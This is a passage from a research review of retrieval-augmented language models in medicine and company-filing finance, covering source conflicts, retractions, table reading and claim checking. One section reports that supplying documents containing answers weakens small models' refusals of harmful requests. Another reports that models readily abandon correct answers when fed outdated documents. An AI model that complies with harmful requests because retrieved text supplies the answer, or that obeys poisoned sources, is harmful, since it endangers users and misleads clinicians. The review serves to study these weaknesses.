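These figures are somewhat inflated because they take the best of six settings for the number of passages. The repairs also don't account for all of the improvement, since ordinary retrieval with 32 passages had already raised Llama to 62.0% on MedMCQA. Still, the weaker model gained on nearly every set, while GPT-4o gained only on the two hardest.

Retrieval did not help GPT-5.4, a newer model, on a more clinical test. The researchers gave it the text of 1,278 Clinical Challenges from the JAMA medical journals, which describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or next step. Conventional retrieval lowered its score by 5.0 percentage points. With both repairs, it still scored 1.0 point lower than it did without retrieval. That gap could be due to chance, but the repairs at best brought the score back to its unaided level. They also relied on an 8-billion-parameter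 model to select the text given to GPT-5.4, a far more capable model.

### Whether stronger models need retrieval

A 2024 benchmark found that retrieval raised accuracy on medical questions by up to 18% in models such as GPT-3.5, as Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. Retrieval has since looked much less helpful, and one explanation is that newer models already know the material in these tests.

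Retrieving the same passages can help a weak model and harm a strong one. For example, if retrieval corrects a quarter of a model's wrong answers and spoils 3% of its right ones, a model that scores 50% unaided gains 12.5 points and loses 1.5, so it ends up 11 points better. A model that scores 92% unaided gains only 2 points and loses about 2.8, so it ends up slightly worse.

Ren found something similar while building the assistant for midwives in Zanzibar. On health questions with marking criteria written by physicians, adding passages lowered the score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 0.01 points and that of a 33-billion-parameter model by 0.10. The second drop is large, since models of about that size scored around 0.26 unaided. An AI judge did the scoring, though Ren had checked it against physicians' ratings.

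Textbook passages may not help small models either. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Google model on licensing exam questions. The medical version's accuracy was 6.8 points higher than the general version's, while adding textbook passages made no significant difference to either. The paper suggests that the medical version had already learned much of the textbook content. It also notes that these questions mostly require reasoning from a patient's symptoms, which a retrieved passage can't replace.

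Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the problem instead to models' poor use of what they retrieve. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. Retrieval usually changed the results by no more than one or two points. For written answers, the source of the passages hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.86 with passages from medical textbooks and 13.90 with passages from Yahoo Answers, where members of the public answered each other's questions.

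That near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, so an answer with a dangerous dose can score almost as well as one with the correct dose. The researchers also didn't check whether the passages were relevant. If most textbook passages were irrelevant to the question, even a model that used evidence perfectly would have gained little from them.

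Ren's tests separate the two explanations better. A new search model raised the share of useful passages for a set of Kenyan clinical cases from 27% to 40%, but the answers contained no more of the key facts than before. With the improved prompt, the assistant included 28% of the key facts with retrieval and 33% without. Better search results were not enough, at least for that small model, and the Yale study found failures at both stages, so a developer who fixes only the search may see little improvement.

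But the case against retrieval has a serious gap, because most of these tests use established knowledge. Exam questions need settled answers, and textbooks and websites have usually repeated those answers many times before researchers test a model on the questions. Some models may also have seen the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues warn that memorised questions would inflate the scores models get without retrieval and hide some of its benefit.

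Such tests rarely cover a guideline published last month, a hospital's own antibiotic policy or a patient's blood results from this morning. Even a very capable model's weights can't contain this information, which is why attaching the new hepatitis B guideline helped GPT-4 so much in Siepmann and colleagues' test.

Strong models can also gain a lot when the knowledge is merely obscure, as GPT-5.2 did on the unusual cases Lee and colleagues collected. The questions came from case reports published after 2022 that few later papers had cited, so GPT-5.2 had probably learned little about them in training. Most search methods ranked the right report first less than half the time.

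The models still made some errors when they had the right report. In more than 40% of GPT-5.2's errors, it answered a different question from the one asked, for example by adding further treatments when the question asked for the single next step. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made this kind of mistake.

These results suggest that the decision to use retrieval should depend on whether a model's weights already contain the answer to the particular question, rather than on the model's general ability. GPT-5.4 may answer a classic diagnostic puzzle better without retrieved passages but still need them for a dosing rule that changed in the spring. The Yale team had a good opportunity to test this on 2,019 dermatology consultations from hospital records that are not public. But the records could not leave the institution's computers, so the test excluded GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

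Kim and colleagues advise developers to try retrieval on a small set of their own questions before adopting it. That set should include recent changes and local rules, or it will have the same weakness as the exams. Ren kept retrieval in the Zanzibar assistant despite the lower scores, partly so that midwives could trace an answer to its source and get guidance specific to Zanzibar. Tracing an answer this way depends on the model citing passages that support it, which GPT-4o often failed to do in the Yale study.

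### Searching more than once

All the retrieval described so far happens once, before the model has worked on the problem. A doctor who looks something up usually reads the result, notices what is missing and searches again. *SoK* (2026) defines agentic retrieval as retrieval in which the model decides when to search, what to search for and whether the results are good enough.

*Hybrid-IR* (2026) describes a simple version in which the model breaks a complex medical question into smaller ones and answers them in turn. It records those answers and uses them to choose what to look up next, stopping after a set number of rounds.

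Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflict to Consensus*, use disagreement among a model's draft answers to decide whether to search again. The model drafts several answers to a question, and the system stops if they agree. Otherwise, it turns the conflict into new search queries, adds the results to the prompt and has the model try again, with its best earlier drafts listed first. For example, if some drafts called a prolactin level of 28 normal and others called it raised, the system could search for the normal range for that kind of patient. Across seven sets of medical questions, this method raised average accuracy by 6.8 points over the model alone.

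Repeated searching takes longer. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.4% with a single search and took 4.5 seconds per question. The full system averaged 2.8 searches, scored 75.1% and took 8.1 seconds. Its developers had also trained it to reason and to stay faithful to its evidence, so the gain can't be attributed to the extra searches alone.

These systems also need some protection from distraction, since each search adds more text. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that raw passages distracted the answering model in early trials. Its system therefore uses an "Evidence Curator", which keeps only passages that address the gap in the current answer and condenses them into five to eight points. The system also leaves out Wikipedia, which had added noise without improving accuracy.

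More searching does not always help. Lee and colleagues gave their case reports to a version of OpenAI's o4-mini built for "deep research", which plans and runs many searches on its own. It answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, slightly below GPT-5.2's score with no reports. DR Tulu, an open model of the same type, answered 19.9% correctly. Ordinary retrieval with a few reports in the prompt did far better.

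Wu and colleagues' method can also miss outdated knowledge. Disagreement between drafts can reveal that a model is unsure, but Elbadry and colleagues found that a model can be quite sure of an outdated fact. If every draft gives the old hepatitis B threshold of 20,000, the system stops without looking for the 2024 guideline. A compulsory lookup, like the one for savings limits, would catch this.

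## Contradictory and outdated documents among the sources

A compulsory lookup would find the 2024 hepatitis B guideline, but it might also return the 2015 one, because both cover the same disease in similar words. The model then has to work out which to follow. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested how disagreement among retrieved documents affects answers about medicines.

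They asked the same six questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to use it and what its side effects are. The reference answers came from patient leaflets published by Australia's medicines regulator. For sources, they searched PubMed for abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and kept up to 20 per question, spread across different years. The search found nothing for 402 of the medicines.

Software then scored how much each abstract contradicted the others. It paired similar sentences from different abstracts, and a classifier estimated the probability that one contradicted the other. Each model answered from five abstracts, either the best matches for the question, the most contradictory or the least contradictory. The table shows how much the answers' wording overlapped with the leaflets', from 0 to 1.

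| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-3 (0.27 billion parameters) | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.118 | 0.114 |

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts cut the overlap by an average of 18.2%, but the drop calculated from their scores is about 13%. Most of that drop also occurs with the least contradictory abstracts, probably because they match the question less well, so even 13% overstates the effect of contradiction. The gap between the least and most contradictory sets is only 3.5%.

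A second measure, which compares the meaning of the answer with that of the leaflet, was about 5% lower for the most contradictory sets than for the most similar ones. Neither measure tests whether an answer is true or self-consistent. The experiment also shows little about outdated sources, because no condition changed only the age of the abstracts.

### What models do when sources disagree

If a model learned in training that the dose of a drug is 10 mg, but a retrieved passage gives 5 mg, the model can use the dose in the passage, use the one it learned, blend the two ("5 to 10 mg") or report the disagreement. It has similar options when two passages disagree.

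Models usually follow the source they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied source about 94% to 100% of the time. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested the effect of outdated sources. They collected 317 recommendations and rules that had been reversed, 87 of them in medicine, and gave models a document supporting the old answer. GPT-5.5 abandoned its correct answer in 74 of 83 medical cases.

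The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. When the prompt only presented the old document and its year, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 37%. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%. The NICE system's model has instructions to use only the retrieved passages, so an old guideline left in its corpus could cause similar errors.

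With the plainer prompt, the two models kept 63% to 70% of their correct answers. Relying on the knowledge in its weights can therefore protect a model from a bad source, but it can also stop the model from accepting a correction. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time, which are the facts most likely to need updating.

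Blending is harder to count, because most of these tests sort answers into old and new. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) took summaries of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with something absurd or dangerous. Given a trial of a "SIM card", one model suggested that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. It had blended the false source with its own medical knowledge to produce a treatment found in neither.

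Mo and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 809 questions with altered treatments. Once a model had the trial summaries, its reasoning almost never mentioned that the treatment was implausible. For toxic substances such as mustard gas, up to 80% of responses showed no hesitation. Even when the prompt asked for scepticism, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. The questions asked what the supplied studies showed, so some answers could be defended as faithful summaries, but a patient would still need to know that the treatment was toxic.

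When two sources disagree, a language model's answer can depend on their order. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, gave five models 59 pairs of passages from EU law, each consisting of an original error and its official correction. Without labels, the models chose the correction 53% of the time, close to chance. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second.

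*HealthContradict* (2025) found a similar weakness with health questions. Every model did worse with one correct and one incorrect document than with no documents. For one biomedical model, moving the correct document after the incorrect one raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points.

### Why neither source nor model is always right

Qwen2.5-7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly without documents. Given a current document, it corrected 35 of its 36 wrong answers, but given an outdated one, it changed 39 of its 51 correct answers to wrong ones. A fixed rule of trusting the model would lose the 35 corrections, and a fixed rule of trusting the source would allow the 39 new errors.

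Outdated sources, like irrelevant passages, do more harm to stronger models. On recent medical changes, Qwen2.5-7B was right 61% of the time without sources, and DeepSeek-V3 was right 90% of the time. If 80% of the sources were current, always following them would make Qwen2.5-7B more accurate but DeepSeek-V3 less accurate.

Showing models the date was not enough to make them handle outdated documents reliably in a test by Ahmed and colleagues. For each of 50 reversals, the researchers kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer. The model should have followed the document while it was valid and switched once it was not. Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7.

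When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on whether the information was in a sentence or a table. Smaller models improved much less. A label such as "replaced in March 2025" is therefore more useful than a publication date, from which the model must infer whether the document has been replaced.

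Gracia got a similar result by labelling each passage with its date and whether it was the original text or the correction. The four larger models then chose the correction at least 99% of the time. These labels almost gave away the answer, but a retrieval system could supply the same information. Gracia co-founded a company that sells knowledge tools for businesses, and relied mainly on an AI model to read and classify the material.

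### Ranking an old and a new dose

Suppose a doctor asks for the daily dose of a drug for an 80-year-old. In this invented example, the search finds four documents:

- The 2019 national guideline recommends 10 mg for all adults.
- The 2025 edition, which replaced it, recommends 5 mg for people over 75.
- A 2026 trial recommends 20 mg, but the journal has retracted it.
- A clinic's 2026 web page still recommends 10 mg.

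A system that ranks by similarity alone might put the new guideline last, because similarity measures how well a passage matches the question. The next column of the table adds the date, using a simplified version of the formula from Javadi and colleagues:

0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × recency

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document to 1 for the newest. The 2025 guideline comes six years into a seven-year range, so its recency is 6/7, or 0.86. Its score is 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.86. The last column multiplies that score by a weight for the type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies similarity by such a weight. The weights here are 1 for a national guideline, 0.7 for a trial and 0.3 for a clinic's web page.

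| Document | Dose | Similarity | With date | With date and authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 trial (retracted) | 20 mg | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 2019 guideline (replaced) | 10 mg | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2026 clinic web page | 10 mg | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 2025 guideline | 5 mg | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Adding the date to the ranking moves the old guideline to the bottom but leaves the retracted trial at the top. Adding authority puts the new guideline first. But the NICE system gives its model ten passages, so all four documents could still reach the prompt, and the model might answer "5 to 20 mg".

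The system should therefore filter out retracted and replaced documents before ranking. Removing the retracted trial and the old guideline leaves only the 2025 guideline and the web page. A good answer would give 5 mg and mention that the guideline lowered the dose from 10 mg in 2025, which matters if the patient already has a prescription for 10 mg.

A stronger preference for new documents would not replace these filters. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a document weight that falls to 1/2 after one year, 1/16 after two and 1/512 after three. That may suit questions about a particular year, but it would give almost no weight to a guideline that has needed no revision since 2023.

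Ahmed and colleagues tested ranking documents by both date and relevance, with one current and two outdated documents for each question. With this ranking, the share of correct answers that the models abandoned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

All these methods depend on finding the newer document. A revised rule often differs from the old one by a single number, so the search scores both about equally. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy changing from "30 days" to "60 days". It also cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions and answered 90% of questions about them correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

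A search can miss a recall notice because the notice may share few words with a question about whether a drug has approval. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) addresses this by first finding a relevant document and then looking up later notices about the same drug. On records from the US Food and Drug Administration, this raised the success rate from 6.4% to 77.4%. A search succeeded only if it found the document in force and every notice that overrode another result.

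Two sources can contradict each other even when both are current. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) points out that guidelines from different organisations can conflict, especially for patients with several conditions. The newer guideline is not necessarily right. The system should report both recommendations, who issued them and which patients they cover, so that the doctor can decide.

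Adding more sources can also make an answer worse. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which a system found the right guideline, but a web search then added other documents and the model answered incorrectly. Overall, search tools improved the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on evolving guidelines only slightly, and sometimes lowered it.

### Retracted papers and an invented disease

A retracted paper can look as authoritative as any other, since it may have appeared in a respected journal and been cited hundreds of times. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, the collection contains no mention of the retraction.

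Models are poor at recognising retractions from their weights. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted.

Search tools don't reliably handle retracted papers. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer et al., 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. Each tool got five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including requests for an overview of the paper's topic, a summary of the paper and the reason for its retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the papers. Three tools designed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't answer all five correctly for any paper.

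A tool can also appear safer because it fails to find a retracted paper. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers, compared with 53 for Grok 3 and one for DeepSeek. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's low figure doesn't show that it recognised the retractions.

Information about which papers have been retracted is easy to get. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that OpenAlex, a public index of research, marked 392 as retracted. A medical search system could check each paper against an index like this before passing it to the model.

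That check would not have caught bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers without peer review) about it early in 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

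Anyone who read the papers could tell they were a hoax, since they thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and one stated that the entire paper was made up. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described only symptoms, chatbots suggested bixonimania after ruling out more common conditions. She attributes this largely to training data, but the answers appeared within months of the first posts, so live search more likely explains at least some of them.

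Researchers then cited the fake work, which made it look more credible. One of the papers that cited it, on dark skin around the eyes, appeared in Cureus. The journal withdrew the paper in March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", according to *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026). The paper's authors disagreed with the decision. Futurism reports that the journal acted after Nature asked about the references.

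Ranking sources by date and authority could have made this worse, since the preprints were new and appeared to come from university researchers. A closed corpus of clinical guidelines would probably have excluded them. An open search would need to check whether other sources describe the condition independently or only cite the preprints.

### When an accurate answer is unsafe

Retrieval can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* with 346 questions on subjects such as violence, fraud and self-harm. They gave five small open-weight models either no documents, random harmless documents, documents on the same topic without the answer, or documents that contained the answer.

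All five models gave the most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer. Without documents, they answered 6% to 26% of the questions accurately, depending on the model. With documents that contained the answer, this rose to between 41% and 91%. Automated judges did not count every accurate answer as harmful, but their harmfulness ratings also rose for every model.

With documents on the same topic, three models returned to about their original rate of harmful responses or below it, Phi-4 was slightly above it, and Qwen2.5-7B was clearly above it. Random documents produced the fewest harmful responses, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the weaker refusals. But many of the refusals with random documents were for lack of information, and a model that declines only for that reason may comply once a search supplies the answer.

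An answer can be supported by its sources and still be harmful. A harmful answer copied accurately from a document would get full marks for faithfulness and citation support, and better retrieval would make it more accurate. For example, a hospital's toxicology reference may be current and authoritative but still be dangerous to quote to someone who is considering self-harm. Checking the answer against the reference would not reveal the danger, so the system also needs to consider what the person intends to do with the answer.

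## Figures from company filings

A public company's annual accounts are official, audited and clearly dated, so a system that answers from them avoids most of the conflicts between sources that make medical search difficult. It can still find the right document and misread a figure in it. US companies file an annual report called a 10-K and quarterly reports called 10-Qs with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a single filing can be 250 pages long.

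### Why a passage search is not enough

A search like the one in the NICE system ranks passages by meaning and wording. But a company's income statement has almost the same wording every year, and each one repeats earlier years' figures for comparison, so the search can easily return an income statement from the wrong year or from a competitor.

Even the right table can be impossible to interpret after software splits it into passages. A row might read "Operating income 150 154", with the years in a header above it and the unit in a note at the top of the page. Without the header and the note, a model cannot determine from the passage which year the 150 belongs to or whether it means $150 million or $150,000.

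Many answers also appear nowhere in the filing. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) sorted 8,908 questions about company filings by what they required. Only 28% could be answered just by finding information, while 66% involved calculating or comparing numbers.

Suppose a company had operating income of $150 million on revenue of $1,000 million in 2025. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was 150/1,000 = 15.0%. In 2024 it had operating income of $154 million on revenue of $1,100 million, a margin of 14.0%. If a model divides the 2025 income by the 2024 revenue, it gets 150/1,100 = 13.6%. Both numbers come from the company's filing and the division is correct, but an analyst would conclude that the margin had fallen when it had risen.

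### From FinanceBench to current models

FinanceBench has 10,231 questions about 40 companies. Islam and colleagues tested several models on 150 of the questions and checked every answer by hand. When GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, had to search all the filings, it failed on 81% of the questions. It declined to answer 68% of the questions and answered 13% wrongly.

| Model and what it could use | Right | Wrong | No answer |
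|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, search across all filings | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, search across all filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, search within the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, the filing itself in the prompt | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, the right pages | 85% | 15% | 0% |

With the same kind of search, Llama 2 answered as many questions correctly as GPT-4-Turbo but gave five times as many wrong answers, so an analyst would be much safer with GPT-4-Turbo. When GPT-4-Turbo had better access to the filing, it refused less often and gave more right answers, but no fewer wrong ones.

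Newer models do far better when they can search repeatedly. In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini tools to search a collection of filings, look for words within one document and open up to 1,800 lines of it at a time. The model answered 92% of the FinanceBench questions correctly, close to the 94% it scored when the researchers supplied the right pages.

The reported score of 24% for ordinary retrieval is only a rough comparison. The exact figure is 24.24%, which is not a possible share of 150 questions, so it probably comes from a different sample or an average of several runs. The repeated searching used about 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. The 150 questions and their answers have been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them.

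Models score lower on harder tests such as Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), whose 927 questions often require several filings and some knowledge of industry conventions. It is the successor to *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), which had 537 expert-written questions. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 56.3%. An answer scored nothing if it missed an essential fact, and no model answered more than about 46% of the questions entirely correctly. The best scores exceeded 70% for summarising filings and calculating reported figures, but reached only 23% for building financial models and for analysing the prices paid in past takeovers.

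Some of the lost marks depend on interpretation. US health insurers owe policyholders a rebate if they spend too little of their premiums on care, and one question asked whether Centene had to pay one in 2020 or 2025. The model gave company-wide spending ratios of 86.2% and 91.9%, both above the 85% minimum. But it answered that Centene did pay rebates, because the rule applies to individual plans, and cited a news report that a subsidiary had paid $87.5 million in Missouri. The model lost marks because the marking scheme required "no rebate" for both years, though its answer seems at least as defensible.

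### Reading a value from a table

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FAITH*, tested whether models read tables correctly when given the right ones. They took sentences from the 10-K annual reports of S&P 500 companies, hid a number in each, and asked models to restore it from the report's tables and the surrounding text. For example, a model might have to complete "revenue increased by ___ in 2024" from a table containing both years' revenue.

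The paper used two sets of numbers. Financial experts checked the smaller set of 300 by hand and sorted it by the work each number required. The larger set had 2,406 numbers from 453 companies.

| Model | All 300 | Look up one figure (212) | Compare values of one measure (58) | Combine two measures (22) | Combine several measures or steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.0% | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
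| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.0% | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

An operating margin combines two measures, so GPT-4.1 might get about a quarter of such figures wrong even when given the table. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the two best models failed on 10% to 20% of the most complex calculations in the larger set. But that set had only ten such calculations, so one model made one error and the other made two.

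The larger set may also make the strongest models look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that the tables contained enough information to restore it. This probably removed some of the hardest cases, as the researchers acknowledge.

One common error was giving the right digits at the wrong scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting this alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the larger set from 37.0% to 57.7%. Other errors came from using only part of the evidence. In one report, a property fund bought 90% of a venture that acquired a shopping centre for $62.1 million. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 calculated the fund's payment as 90% of $62.1 million, or $55.9 million, even though the venture had borrowed much of the money.

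Gemini 2.5 Pro found the loan in a table, which listed an 18.1% share of the debt as $7.2 million. From this it calculated total debt of about $39.7 million. It subtracted the debt from the price, leaving $22.4 million, and took 90% of that to get the correct payment of $20.2 million. The incorrect answer of $55.9 million, like the 13.6% margin, comes from real figures and correct arithmetic.

Asking a model to quote its source does not prevent such errors. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) gave ten small open-weight models 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings. Each model had to give the figure, its page and a quotation, and software checked that the quotation was on the page and contained the figure. 944 wrong answers passed every check. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column.

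One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. The line in the filing reads "(1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145", where brackets mark negative numbers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B quoted the line exactly but answered −2,874 instead of the correct 3,145.

Letting models retry after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and clearly increased it for four models. A model can pass the check by finding any line that contains its wrong number. Having models reason before answering worked better, and halved the wrong answers that passed for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 112 to 56.

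### Structured data and calculation in code

A system can avoid much of this by taking figures from structured data instead of a page of text. US filings already contain machine-readable tags, in the inline XBRL format, that record each figure's value, unit, scale and period. Nandula used these tags as the answer key. Software could use the same tags to retrieve 150 as "operating income, 2025, millions of dollars", so the model would not need to work out which column the number came from.

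Ordinary code can then calculate the margin and require both inputs to match in company, period and currency. It would reject 150/1,100 because the two figures belong to different years. The model still has to choose the right measure and formula. If a user asks about "profit" and the model selects operating income when the user meant net income, the answer will be wrong even though the code's arithmetic is correct.

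In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) measured how much structured data can help. On 500 questions, each asking for a specific number, Claude Opus scored 90.8% with access to a financial database and 19.8% with web search alone. The gap was only a quarter to a third as large for models from OpenAI and Google, so Claude's result may not be typical. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells financial data.

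Models can confuse financial periods even when they use a database. They scored 5.6 points higher on US companies than on others, which Kim and Huang attribute to differences in how companies name their financial years. One company may call the year that ends in March 2026 "fiscal 2025", while another calls it "fiscal 2026". A system should therefore store each period's start and end dates as well as its name.

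### Checking an answer claim by claim

Written analysis mixes figures with comparisons and explanations, so a single database lookup can't produce all of it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks a draft after a model writes it. The system first retrieves text and tables from the filings, keeping the row and column headers attached to the figures. It then splits the draft into separate claims and sorts them into six types, because each type needs a different check. The examples below use the invented company from earlier.

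| Type of claim | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Revenue was $1,000 million" | Match the value, unit, period and company to a table cell |
| Temporal | "Revenue fell in 2025" | Confirm the period |
| Entity and attribute | "Jane Smith is finance director" | Match the name to the role |
| Comparative | "Revenue fell by 9%" | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | "SEC Rule 10b-5 requires this" | Look the rule up |
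| Computational | "The operating margin was 13.6%" | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

For the last claim, FinGround would find the operating margin formula among its 47 templates, fetch operating income and revenue for 2025 from the tables, and calculate 15.0%. It allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding, so a claim of 13.6% would fail.

A small model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or, if FinGround found no relevant evidence, unverifiable. FinGround keeps the supported claims and rewrites the others, searching again if necessary and citing the source paragraph or table cell. In this case the new sentence would give the margin as 15.0% and cite the cells containing 150 and 1,000. If three or more claims need rewriting, FinGround writes the whole answer again. If a company has since restated a figure, it uses the latest filing and points out the conflict.

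A system with both a better search and a checker might succeed entirely because of the search. To separate the two effects, Guo and colleagues also gave the competing systems the text that FinGround had retrieved, so any remaining difference had to come from what each system did with that text. The table shows the results on FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings.

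| System | Unsupported claims | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, its original retrieval | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o, FinGround's retrieval | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 75.1% |

Better retrieval and checking each accounted for about half of the fall in unsupported claims. With the same retrieval, checking cut unsupported claims by 68%. When claims were not sorted by type, the unsupported share doubled to 7.2%.

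Checking claims did not produce more correct answers. A system can lower its share of unsupported claims by making fewer claims. When FinGround deleted faulty claims instead of rewriting them, the unsupported share stayed at 3.6% but accuracy fell to 70.2%. On FinanceBench, FinGround answered 67.9% of questions correctly, well below the 92% that Suresh and colleagues reported for a newer model with better search tools. The two studies graded answers differently, but a checker can't make up for a weak search or a weak model.

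The rewriting added errors in 4.1% of the claims that Guo and colleagues examined. In one case, a company's operating margin rose by 1.1 percentage points, but the draft gave 3.2 and the rewritten version gave 1.2. FinGround also misses more errors when the false figure is close to the true one, catching 71.4% of those within 5% of the true figure. If the true margin is 15.0%, a false figure of 14.8% could therefore be harder to catch than 13.6%.

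Twenty-four analysts at one financial firm tried FinGround on 1,847 questions over four weeks. They reported 27 errors it had missed, more than half of them in calculated figures. The true number is probably higher, because the analysts could report only errors they noticed. They strongly preferred citations to a table cell over citations to a paragraph, because they could check a cell in seconds.

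### Errors that confidence hides

A firm can't have someone check every answer, so it must choose which ones to review. Reviewing only the answers a model is least confident in misses the errors it makes with high confidence. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether those errors could be detected from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

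Wang tested three models, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters, on about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA, another set based on company reports. Each question came with the relevant text and table. Wang counted an answer as confident if the model reached the same result in eight further attempts. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

Wang then trained a probe, a simple classifier like the one Elbadry and colleagues used for outdated facts, to estimate from the model's activations whether an answer is right. The table compares the probe's AUROC scores on confident FinQA answers with those of the best of several ordinary signals, such as the probability the model gave to its words or its reply when asked whether its answer was true. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

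| Model | Best ordinary signal | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62 | 0.76 |

So the activations do contain information about errors that the models' confidence doesn't reflect, but a control test makes the probe less impressive. Wang trained the same kind of classifier on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which has no learned knowledge of finance, and it still scored about 0.63 over all answers in a smaller trial. Some questions are harder than others, and features of the text can indicate which. A probe score of 0.77 is therefore better judged against 0.63 than against 0.5.

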